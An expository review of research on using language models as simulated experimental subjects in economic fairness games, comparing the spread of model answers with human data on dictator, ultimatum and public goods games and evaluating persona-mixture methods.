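# Do language models reproduce the spread of human fairness and altruism when they simulate experimental subjects?

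## How people differ in fairness and altruism, and how to tell whether a model does

Economists use the term "social preferences" for how much, and in what way, a person cares about what other people receive. They infer these preferences from choices involving money. In the simplest experiment, someone gets $10 and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger. Anyone who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing, and many people do this. Many others split the money evenly, and a few give it all away. About forty years of experiments have produced a fairly detailed picture of these differences.

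Researchers have recently begun to put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through the same experiments. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists standing in for human subjects among the early uses of these models in economics. A model that answers in place of a participant is called a silicon subject, and a set of such answers is a silicon sample. A thousand answers cost little and need no laboratory. People disagree about fairness, so a useful sample has to contain both selfish and generous answers, in roughly the same proportions as a human sample. A simulated sample has collapsed if it concentrates on one or a few choices while the human sample covers many. To detect collapse, researchers need a human benchmark and a way to measure how far the simulated sample is from it.

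### Three games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, often $10, between themselves and an anonymous recipient who has no say. The recipient cannot retaliate, so a gift is hard to explain as strategy.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum such as $10, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts $2, the proposer keeps $8; if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review by Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), reports that proposers often offer half and that responders typically reject low offers, although a responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount. Equal offers in this game therefore reflect both generosity and fear of rejection, though the review also cites evidence that proposers tend to offer more than they think they need to.

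*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) uses a public goods game in which each of four people has 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. Contributors therefore lose 0.6 tokens for each one they put in, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each person ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. Someone who keeps all their tokens while the other three contribute everything ends with 44, the most anyone can earn.

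### What people do

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, the usual reference for dictator games, covers 129 papers. According to the summary in *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (Lehtinen, 2024), about 36% of dictators gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half and 5.4% gave everything. The remaining two-fifths or so gave other amounts, rarely more than half. The average gift was 28.35% of the sum, which falls between the two main peaks at zero and half.

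These shares depend on the set-up. Lehtinen reports that when the recipient is a charity or otherwise deserving, the share of dictators who keep everything falls below 20% and the share who give everything rises above 20%. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment in which John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let dictators give up to $5 more. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. When he also let them take $1 from the recipient, that peak disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2014 reanalysis of Engel's data by Zhang and Ortmann. They found his results robust, except that he had missed a significant effect of the option to take. Comparing a model with people therefore requires data from people who read the same instructions.

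A single gift is also weak evidence of the giver's motive. Someone who splits $10 evenly may want equality, or may care only about the total and be indifferent to who holds it. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, separated these motives by varying the price of giving. Their 176 volunteers, from intermediate and upper-level economics courses, each divided tokens eight or eleven times, and a token could be worth more to one player than to the other. Two of the decisions show how this works, with the chooser's points listed first in brackets and the recipient's second.

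| Motive | 60 tokens, worth 1 point kept or 2 points passed | 60 tokens, worth 2 points kept or 1 point passed |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | keeps all (60, 0) | keeps all (120, 0) |
| Equality-seeking | keeps 40, passes 20 (40, 40) | keeps 20, passes 40 (40, 40) |
| Total-maximizing | passes all (0, 120) | keeps all (120, 0) |

A person who maximizes the total payoff looks altruistic in one choice and selfish in the other, so we can identify the motive only by looking at both choices. This is why economists speak of types, which are stable patterns of social preferences that one person shows across several decisions.

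Andreoni and Miller found that 22.7% of their subjects were perfectly selfish, 14.2% always equalized payoffs, and 6.2% always maximized the total payoff by sending tokens wherever they were worth most. They then assigned everyone else to the nearest of these patterns, which brought the shares to 47.2% selfish, 30.4% equality-seeking and 22.4% total-maximizing. When a token was worth the same to both players, six of the eleven exact total-maximizers kept everything and three split evenly. A standard dictator game, which uses only that equal exchange rate, would therefore have misclassified six of them as selfish and three as equality-seeking.

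Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, did not fix the types in advance. Their subjects, students in Zurich, made 39 dictator choices and 78 choices that followed a kind or an unkind move by the other player. The analysis assumed that the population contains a small number of groups, each with its own preferences and its own level of noise, and estimated the preferences, the group sizes and each person's membership together. Three groups gave the cleanest result:

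- About half the students were moderately altruistic. They would pay 15 cents to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar when they were ahead of that person, and 7 cents when they were behind.
- Another 35 to 40% were strongly altruistic, at 86 cents when ahead and 19 cents when behind.
- About 10% were "behindness averse". When behind, they would pay 78 cents to *reduce* the other person's payoff by a dollar.

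No purely selfish type appeared, although nearly a quarter of Andreoni and Miller's subjects were perfectly selfish. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whether a subject looks selfish depends partly on the prices of giving that the experimenter tries. Andreoni and Miller never let subjects give a dollar for less than 25 cents, so a student willing to pay 15 cents but no more would have kept every token.

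In the public goods game, people differ in how they respond to others. Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave slightly less. Thirteen students, about 30%, were free riders who entered zero in all 21 rows. Six more, 14%, increased their contributions with the others' up to about half the endowment and then cut back. In an ordinary one-off decision, the students contributed 6.7 tokens on average, but free riders averaged 2.0 and conditional cooperators 8.4. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?* lists one replication, from Russia, where Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional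 cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

Most of these subjects were students, which affects the benchmark. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, compared students with a representative sample of the general population. They found inequality-averse, altruistic and selfish types in the general population, but only the altruistic and selfish types among students. Bruhin and colleagues mention a German panel of 3,500 people in which roughly two-thirds disliked inequality whether it favored them or the other person. A model that always splits evenly therefore imitates a Zurich undergraduate less well than a German adult, and it imitates neither group as a whole well.

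### Two ways to write the preferences down

Economists describe a type with a utility function, a formula that turns a pair of payoffs into a score. They assume that a person picks the option with the highest score, perhaps with some error. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula in 1999. For two players it reads:

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

Here *own* and *other* are the two payoffs. The parameter α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, so the person dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead.

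A selfish dictator, whose α and β are both zero, scores 8 by keeping $8 of $10 and giving $2. For an inequality-averse dictator with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the $6 gap lowers the score by 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, to 4.4. An even split scores 5 for both, so the selfish dictator prefers to keep $8 and the inequality-averse one prefers to share. The same parameters also explain rejections in the ultimatum game. An inequality-averse responder offered $2 out of $10 scores 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so they reject the offer.

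Each dollar given away by a dictator who is ahead costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. Under the formula, the dictator therefore keeps everything if β is below one half and gives until the payoffs are equal if β is above one half. A population of such people would produce Engel's two peaks, at nothing and at half, but none of the gifts in between. Real data contain many such gifts, so the formula can be only a first approximation.

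Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin wrote a more general function in 2002. Without its term for returning kindness or unkindness, and for two players, it is a weighted average:

U = (1 − w) × own + w × other

The weight w equals ρ when the person is ahead and σ when the person is behind. A selfish person has ρ = σ = 0 and again scores the $8/$2 split at 8. The inequality-averse person from above has ρ = 0.6 and σ = −0.8 and scores it at 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, as before. The scores match because, for two players, the Fehr-Schmidt function is the special case where ρ = β and σ = −α.

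The Charness-Rabin function also allows for people who value another person's gain even when they are behind. Suppose the choice is between $5 each and a split of $4 for oneself and $10 for the other. An inequality-averse person scores the unequal split at −0.8 and takes the $5. A total-maximizing person, with ρ = σ = 0.5, scores it at 7 and accepts being worse off. According to Capraro and colleagues, Charness and Rabin could account for 68% of the choices in their own experiments with self-interest, 75% with inequality aversion and 97% with positive weights on both payoffs. Part of that gap arises because self-interest is one fixed pair of weights, while the other two labels each cover a range and can therefore fit more choices.

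Bruhin and colleagues use α for the weight a person puts on the other's payoff when behind, so someone who dislikes being behind has a negative α in their paper and a positive one in Fehr and Schmidt's. Someone with weight w will pay up to w/(1 − w) dollars to raise the other's payoff by a dollar, so a weight of 0.25 means a willingness to pay up to 33 cents, not 25.

Both functions also take only payoffs as inputs, whereas people respond to wording as well. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which subjects chose between an equal allocation and an unequal one with a larger total. Subjects chose the unequal allocation more often when the experimenters labeled it "more generous", even though the payoffs were the same. This is relevant to silicon subjects because their whole experiment consists of words.

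### How a silicon sample comes about

To simulate experimental subjects, a researcher puts the experiment's instructions in a prompt, asks the model for a choice, and records the answer. Repeating this a few hundred times, each time in a blank conversation, produces a sample. A prompt that contains only the instructions is called a default prompt. The researcher can also add a persona, which is a description of a person, trait or motive for the model to act out.

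The answers differ between runs because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, with each token's probability proportional to exp(score / temperature). Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives half with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. With the same scores, those probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.99 and 0.01, and the sample looks almost unanimous.

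The scores depend on how the model was trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model given the instructions of a dictator game continues them as such a document plausibly might, with a selfish choice, a generous one or another page of instructions. Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions, followed by preference tuning, in which human or automated raters compare pairs of answers and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a separate scoring model to the raters' comparisons and train the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the scoring model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons directly. Raters in both methods judge only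 which of two answers is better. These judgments are useful for building a helpful assistant, but they don't specify how often each answer should occur, which simulating a population requires.

### The average, the spread, and where the spread comes from

Studies that simulate human subjects with language models often fail to separate three questions: whether the average choice is right, whether the spread of choices is right, and whether that spread comes from stable types or from random noise. A model can match the human average and still get the spread and its source wrong.

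Suppose people divide 100 points, and half of them give 0 while half give 50. If a model gives 25 on every run, both averages are 25, but none of the simulated answers matches a choice that a person made. The Wasserstein distance measures this mismatch as the average distance that choices must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, half the simulated answers must move down 25 points to 0 and half must move up 25 points to 50, so the distance is 25.

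Three other measures are common:

- Standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It describes how widely one sample scatters.
- Entropy measures how evenly a sample distributes itself over the available choices. With p for the share of each choice, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. A unanimous sample has entropy 0, and an even division between two choices has 1 bit.
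- Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares two samples. For every amount, take the share of each sample that gave that amount or less; the distance is the largest gap between the two shares, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

They can disagree badly, as a few invented models show.

| Sample | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from people | Wasserstein distance from people |
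|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: half give 0, half give 50 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that always gives 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Model that gives 20 or 30 equally often | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Model that gives 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 equally often | 25 | 17.1 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 10 |

The model that alternates between 20 and 30 has the same entropy as the people, because entropy does not depend on how far apart the choices are. The model that scatters over six amounts has far more entropy than the people, yet two-thirds of its answers are amounts that no person chose. Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance does not distinguish the 20-or-30 model from the one that always gives 25. Wasserstein distance does better on all of these, but it is measured in the units of the game, so the same error is 25 when the stake is 100 points and 2.50 when it is $10. It is also never quite zero in practice,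 because even two groups drawn from the same human population differ a little by chance. A fair test therefore compares the model's distance from people with the distance between two halves of the human sample.

The average can mislead in real data too. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted a single set of preferences to all their students, the resulting "representative agent" put positive weight on the other person's payoff, whether it was earning more or less than them. Such an agent would never pay to reduce the other person's payoff, except by mistake, but up to 20% of the students paid to do so at some prices.

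No measure in the table can distinguish types of people from noise. A model that reproduced the human distribution perfectly on each of Andreoni and Miller's eight decisions, but drew every answer independently, would score a Wasserstein distance of zero on all of them. Yet its simulated subjects would include no selfish people, egalitarians or any other recognizable type. Andreoni and Miller in effect built this population for a different purpose. They created 50,000 synthetic subjects by drawing each choice at random from the choices that real subjects had made on the same budget, and then checked the synthetic subjects for consistency.

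They checked whether choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of their title. Roughly, a person who picks A when B was available should not later pick B when A was available with money to spare. Suppose someone gives away all 40 tokens when each is worth 3 points kept but only 1 point to the recipient, then keeps all 40 when each is worth 1 point kept and 3 to the recipient. That person fails the test, because no fixed taste for giving could produce both choices. On the eight budgets of the main sessions, 76.4% of the synthetic subjects violated GARP, compared with 13 of the 142 real people who faced those budgets, or about 9%. The two populations have the same distribution of choices on each budget and differ only in how one person's choices relate to each other.

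People's choices are noisy too. Of the 174 students who came to both of Bruhin and colleagues' sessions, the researchers dropped 14 who switched back and forth so often that their preferences could not be estimated. Among the rest, the three groups had similar preferences in both sessions, which were three months apart. A student's type also predicted their behavior in other games almost as well as a separate estimate for that student did.

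In the same study, Bruhin and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × utility), where λ (σ in their notation) is a person's sensitivity to the difference between options. Temperature sampling uses the same formula, with 1/temperature in place of λ. If a model's answer is a single token, raising the temperature therefore has the same effect as lowering a person's λ. The histogram of answers may look more human, but only because one respondent is choosing more randomly, not because respondents with different values have been added.

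Running a default prompt a hundred times is like asking one person the same question a hundred times, if that person had no memory of earlier answers. The variation among the runs therefore appears to be within-person variation, whereas the human benchmark consists mostly of differences between people. A model may settle on a different character at the start of each run and stick to it, but a researcher who collects one answer per run cannot tell. Liang makes a related distinction for economic models, between error that a better model could remove and noise that no model could predict from the same inputs. With one decision per subject, stable differences between subjects are indistinguishable from that noise. To separate the two, a researcher needs several decisions from the same simulated subject, either within one conversation or under one fixed persona, and can then check whether a subject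 who keeps everything at one price of giving behaves like an egoist at other prices.

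## Homo silicus and the first simulated subject pools

Researchers began using language models as experimental subjects in 2022, and the early studies had mixed results on how much the answers varied. Answers usually varied, sometimes in convincingly human ways, when researchers described a different person in each prompt, but they often barely varied when researchers ran one prompt a thousand times. Economists then proposed a way to think about such simulations and a method for combining several personas into a sample that looks more human.

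### Backstories, names and repeated runs

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and surveys of American political opinion. For each human respondent they wrote a short first-person backstory out of that person's own survey answers, covering such things as race, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". The backstories correct for a skew in the training text, whose authors are not a cross-section of Americans. The share of people voting for a candidate is

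P(vote) = sum over backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The survey supplies how common each backstory is, so the model only has to get the vote right given the backstory.

Whether a model can simulate human subjects depends on what Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity: how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in the model match those in particular groups of people. They asked for four kinds of evidence but set no numerical thresholds. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from people's, and should be able to infer from an answer the backstory the model was given. The answer should follow naturally from that backstory, and the associations among answers should match those in human data.

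GPT-3 did well at simulating votes in American elections. Its simulated Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1% in 2012 (40.4% among the human respondents), 43.2% in 2016 (47.7%) and 47.2% in 2020 (41.2%). The correlation between a respondent's reported vote and the vote simulated from their backstory was at least 0.90 in all three years. In a separate test, 2,873 people judged short lists of words describing Republicans or Democrats. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

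Most of the variety in the simulated votes came from the backstories. Argyle and colleagues computed the correlations by rounding GPT-3's probability for each backstory to a single vote, so two respondents with the same backstory always got the same simulated vote. The backstories also included party and ideology, which together predict most Americans' votes. Among people who neither identified with nor leaned toward either party, the correlation fell to 0.31 in 2012, 0.41 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists expect these voters to be hard to predict, and they never claimed to match individuals. But in a dictator game nearly everyone is hard to predict, because an ordinary survey backstory contains nothing that predicts a gift to a stranger as well as party predicts a vote.

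Even in surveys, it is unclear how much the backstories contribute. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares many configurations of a silicon sample and finds that their agreement with human data varies. Some configurations predicted one half of a human sample better than the other half did, but most of those that often did so were given little or no demographic information.

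Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, moved from opinions to behavior. They thought behavior might be harder to simulate because internet text ties political opinions closely to demographic groups, and people do not always act as they say they will. Their simulated responders in the ultimatum game differed only in name. They combined "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups, and formed 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. For each pair, and for each offer from $0 to $10 out of $10, they measured the probability that the model would continue the text with "accept" rather than "reject".

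Small models accepted low and high offers about equally often. The largest model tested on this game almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to what people do. Names also had a consistent effect. Name pairs with a high chance of acceptance at $2 tended to have a high chance at $1, $3 and $4 too, with correlations above 0.9, so the variation was between simulated people and not just noise within one.

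That variation is less reassuring because it came from the subjects' titles and surnames. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time, and the two distributions hardly overlapped. Aher and colleagues relate this to a "chivalry hypothesis" in the human literature, but they note that human experiments have not found consistent gender differences. In the Fehr-Schmidt account, responders who reject $2 differ from those who accept it in how much they mind getting less than the other player, and a title and surname carry very little information about that.

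The same study contains an early example of collapse. Aher and colleagues asked simulated people general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminum. Human guesses scatter widely even when the crowd is accurate. When Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, the median was within 9 pounds of the truth, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. With the newest models in the study, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median simulated guess was exactly right on all five questions that had human data, and the middle half of the guesses were identical. Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion. Earlier GPT models did not show it, so they suggested that the training developers use to make models more truthful may be the cause.

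Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found the same uniformity on questions that, unlike the one about aluminum, have no correct answer. They ran 14 psychology studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, on text-davinci-003, a tuned successor of GPT-3, about a thousand times each at temperature 1. In six of the 14, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned statistical comparison impossible. They named this the "correct answer" effect.

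| Question | People in Many Labs 2 | Model | Model, options in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kiss from a favorite movie star, or $50? | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| Travel to a distant store for a discount on an expensive item? | 32% go | 100% go | over 99% go |
| Is it permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 17% permissible | 0% permissible | under 1% permissible |
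| Political self-description | 38% liberal, 39% moderate, 23% conservative | over 99% conservative | over 99% liberal |

The model's uniform answer sometimes differed from the majority human answer. It would make the trip to the distant store, for example, while two-thirds of people would not. Some uniform answers also depended on the order of the options. When Park and colleagues reversed the options for nine of these answers, six held and three did not. On the political question, one of the three, the model almost always picked whichever option came last. A dictator game with two labeled options should also be tested with the options reversed.

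Park and colleagues also tried to vary the model's answers to the trolley question by giving it a random combination of demographic characteristics in each run. The model still judged the push impermissible in all 982 runs, although personas of roughly the same kind had produced a realistic electorate in its predecessor, GPT-3.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, which found that models agreed with people on some outcomes and distorted groups on others. It also cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied widely from item to item.

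### A model of people, judged by its use

Economists have long reasoned with *homo economicus*, a rational agent that few of them take for an accurate description of people. An economist gives it a budget, some information and some preferences, places it in a situation, and deduces what it would do. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose using a language model in the same way and call it *homo silicus*. The researcher gives it endowments and preferences in a prompt, then finds out what it does by simulation rather than by mathematics. Horton and colleagues accept that any particular *homo silicus* is wrong, as every model is, but think it could still be useful.

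The idea dates from a 2023 draft that used GPT-3. The February 2026 version replaces the old models and adds a method for calibrating samples. Its authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the simulation code and the documentation for their software.

Horton and colleagues give two reasons to expect such simulations to be informative. Developers train language models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and the training text contains a great deal about economic life, both in published social science and in ordinary writing where people haggle, complain about prices or explain a decision. Horton and colleagues cite, for example, a verse from Proverbs in which a buyer disparages the goods and then boasts about the purchase. A model can learn from this that bargainers are not always candid, even without having read bargaining theory.

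They describe *homo silicus* as theory "in flexibly executable form". The Charness-Rabin utility function is less flexible. Once a researcher has estimated ρ and σ, it predicts choices between two-person allocations, but it can't predict what a dictator with two recipients will do or account for the fact that half the participants are friends. A language model produces an answer in both cases because the researcher can add the new facts to the prompt.

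Horton and colleagues hold that simulated results still need confirmation from human subjects. They mainly recommend using simulations to prepare experiments by trying out wordings, exploring which parameters matter, and estimating how many subjects a study will need. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since a simulation can be useful just by pointing researchers toward experiments worth running. But estimating the number of subjects still requires a realistic spread, because that number grows with the variance of the subjects' choices. If the simulated choices vary too little, researchers will underestimate how many subjects they need.

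In discussing the spread of answers, Horton and colleagues argue that a language model is more like a random number generator than a weighted average of its training text, which is how critics sometimes describe its answers. If the model had read millions of reports of random draws between 0 and 1, they argue, it would return any number in that range about equally often instead of repeatedly answering 0.5.

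That fairly describes the goal of next-token training, which rewards a model for giving each continuation its true probability, but the description fits some of their results less well. In one simulation, they asked GPT-4 to judge a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They used six political personas and four price rises, and ran each combination 100 times. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

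### Six dictator games

Horton and colleagues tested *homo silicus* on social preferences with six dictator games from Charness and Rabin's 2002 experiments. In each game, person B chooses between two fixed allocations, "Left" and "Right", for herself and person A. In the game called Barc2, Left gives both players 400, while Right gives A 750 and B 375. Choosing Right therefore raises A's payoff by 350 and lowers B's by 25, leaving B with half as much as A. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, 52% of subjects chose Left.

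The simulations used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each model played each game 100 times at temperature 1. With the default prompt, each model chose consistently across runs, and its choices were far from the human split. Llama 3 tended to choose what was best for B, while the other three tended to choose the larger total. Results from a default prompt therefore reflect the particular model, and a researcher who tried only one would have drawn different conclusions about human nature depending on which model it was.

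They then gave each model a one-sentence persona, instructing it to care only about fairness between the players, only about their total payoff, or only about its own payoff. All four models' choices followed the assigned motive almost perfectly. The main exception was a game called Berk23, in which Left gives A 800 and B 200, and Right gives both of them nothing. Someone who cares only about equality should choose Right, but Llama 3 and DeepSeek did not.

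In a footnote, Horton and colleagues suggest why prompts that state a preference may work where demographic prompts often fail. If the prompt describes a 30-year-old man, the model has to infer how he would behave in this particular game, and it may fall back on a caricature. It has almost nothing to infer if the prompt tells it to care only about its own payoff.

In most of these games, arithmetic determines which one option fits each motive, which limits what the result means because the test is largely one of following instructions. A model that passes can act out an assigned motive, but it could presumably do so just as faithfully with a motive that no human has ever had.

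### Mixing three motives

Because the personas behave so predictably, a researcher can combine them into a sample. Horton and colleagues did this in three steps.

They first wrote each persona's behavior as a vector of six numbers, each giving the share of runs in which it chose Left in one game. GPT-4o's efficiency persona, which cares about the total, chose Left only in Berk23, the fourth game, so its vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The human subjects have a vector of the same kind, which begins with 0.52 for Barc2.

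Next they looked for the weights on the efficient, inequality-averse and self-interested personas that bring the mixture as close as possible to the human vector. In symbols, they minimized

‖w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S − v_human‖²

where no weight may be negative and the three must add up to 1. For GPT-4o the solution was 0.37 efficient, 0.10 inequality-averse and 0.53 self-interested.

Finally they used the weights as probabilities for assigning personas. Each simulated subject keeps its persona from game to game.

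Four of the six games show how well such a mixture can fit. The values in the last column follow from the weights if every persona acts exactly according to its motive.

| Game | Left (A, B) | Right (A, B) | People choosing Left | GPT-4o mixture choosing Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 52% | 63% |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 67% | 53% |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 27% | 53% |
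| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 78% | 53% |

In Barc2, both the self-interested and the inequality-averse personas choose Left, so their weights of 0.53 and 0.10 give a Left share of 63%. In the other three games, only the self-interested persona chooses Left. (In Berk26 the two options have equal totals, and GPT-4o's efficiency persona chose Right.) The mixture therefore predicts the same Left share in all three games whatever the weights, here 53%, while the human shares range from 27% to 78%.

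In both Barc8 and Berk15, B can give up 100 so that A gains 400. Most people refused in Barc8, where giving would put them behind, and most agreed in Berk15, where it would make the players equal. The Charness-Rabin function can account for both results with an intermediate type. Someone who puts a weight of 0.3 on the other person's payoff when ahead and none when behind scores Left at 510 and Right at 500 in Barc8, but Left at 550 and Right at 600 in Berk15. This type makes the majority's choice in all four games. Such moderate types were also the norm among Bruhin and colleagues' students. A sample made of three extreme motives is more varied than one produced by a default prompt, but it leaves out the type that seems most common.

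The weights also depend on the model. They were 0.49 efficient and 0.51 self-interested for Llama 3, and 0.44 and 0.56 for both Claude and DeepSeek. None of the three mixes included inequality-averse subjects, although Andreoni and Miller found many equality-seekers among people. If the weights measured how common each motive is among people, they should not change with the model. It is safer to read them as the mix of motives that makes a particular model match particular data.

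Horton and colleagues then tested the recipes on new games, which they had not used to find the recipes. In these two-stage games, person A either takes a fixed allocation or lets B choose between two others, and B has to choose before learning what A did. The motives are harder to apply here. In one game, for example, a self-interested A must decide between a certain 500 and either 800 or 0, depending on B's choice. For each model, they drew 100 simulated subjects according to the weights, and each subject played every game five times in each role.

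The mean squared error in the share choosing Left fell from 0.182 with default prompts to 0.094 with the mixtures. In root-mean-square terms, the typical gap between simulated and human shares shrank from about 43 percentage points to about 31. This is progress on games with a different structure, but 31 points is still a large error. Predicting a 50–50 split in every game would have been more accurate, unless the human choices were typically more lopsided than about 81 to 19.

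The test supports the claim that these models can simulate types of social preference, and that the types carry over to related games to some degree. It provides no evidence that the models can predict how common each type is, because the shares came from Charness and Rabin's human subjects. Without those subjects, a researcher would have had no reason to make 37% of the sample efficient rather than 5% or 90%.

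Horton and colleagues consider it too strong to conclude from the improved fit that human dictators really are mixtures of these three types, because nobody yet knows why a given prompt improves a model's predictions.

### Memorized experiments

Horton and colleagues acknowledge that Charness and Rabin's paper is almost certainly in the training data of all four models, so a model might match people's choices by recalling the published results. They reply that the models failed to reproduce the paper's percentages under the default prompts, so they were evidently not reciting them.

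They also argue that memory can be helpful. A student who has memorized the definition of a Nash equilibrium can apply it to a new game, while memorizing that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help when the payoffs change. They tried to find out which kind of memory a model was using by changing the materials.

Horton and colleagues varied the snow-shovel question from a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, in which 82% of people called a price rise from $15 to $20 unfair or very unfair. They translated the question into ten languages, then had GPT-4 write ten variants with other products and occasions and ten more intended to draw different answers. In every version, right-leaning personas generally judged the price rises fairer than left-leaning ones did. The only notable exceptions were in the translations, where "liberal" personas found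 the rises fairer than "moderate" ones did.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one memorized vignette. They are less informative about the spread, because they concern the direction of a difference between personas, and a political stereotype could still produce that difference after translation, just as real knowledge could. They also don't cover the dictator games. The two-stage games that Horton and colleagues used as a test come from the same 2002 paper as the games they used for fitting, so both were probably in the models' training data.

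A subtler problem is that a model whose training text includes the theory of inequality aversion can act out that theory on request, whether or not people behave that way, even if it recalls no experimental results. Horton and colleagues call this performativity and regard it as a possible advantage, provided the theory is correct. That is reasonable when the goal is to predict behavior, but using the simulation to test the theory is close to circular.

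### Motives against arbitrary instructions

A stronger safeguard against memorization is to use games that did not exist when the developers trained the model. Manning and Horton (2025) did this in *General Social Agents*, the source of the mixture method. They also examined which personas can be trusted in a new setting, since some prompt can match almost any human distribution. In their example, people offer between $6 and $9 in a $20 dictator game. A model told to pick a random number from 6 to 9 fits those data very well, but the instruction makes no sense in a $5 game. A model told to be self-interested but fair might fit both games. Manning and Horton therefore choose personas based on a theory of the behavior, fit the weights on one game, and check them on a different one.

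Their main experiments test strategic reasoning rather than generosity. In the 11–20 game, each of two players requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. Of 108 students in the original experiment, 32% requested 17, 30% requested 18 and 12% requested 19, with the rest spread across other amounts. GPT-4o with the default prompt requested 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

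Manning and Horton measured the mismatch between model and human choices with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the model gives less probability to choices that people often make. A mixture of personas that differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned reduced the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3. With the same persona weights, the divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in one variant of the game and from 0.95 to 0.28 in another.

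Arbitrary personas failed in two ways. Personas based on historical figures, such as Julius Caesar and Confucius, or on the 16 Myers-Briggs types barely changed the model's choices, so even the best mixtures of them left the divergence above 2. A set of agents each told to always pick a particular number matched the original data perfectly, but did worse than the default prompt on both variants because the agents kept picking the same numbers. Horton and colleagues report a similar contrast in Charness and Rabin's games, where social-preference personas improved the fit but giving agents hobbies or favorite television shows did little.

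For the largest test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new games by combining features such as the range of choices and the bonus rule. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the mixture, which they had fixed months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as default GPT-4o did and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. Recall of published results can hardly explain this, since almost none of these games had ever been played.

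This is better evidence of generalization than the two-stage dictator games offer, though it concerns reasoning about an opponent and provides little evidence about fairness. A good part of the added spread also lies within subjects rather than between them, because about 80% of the weight in the mixture went to two personas whose instructions make a single simulated subject inconsistent. One "varies" among one, two and three steps of reasoning, and the other varies among zero to five. In the dictator games, each simulated subject keeps a single motive, which is closer to how economists think of types, even if few real people have a motive so pure.

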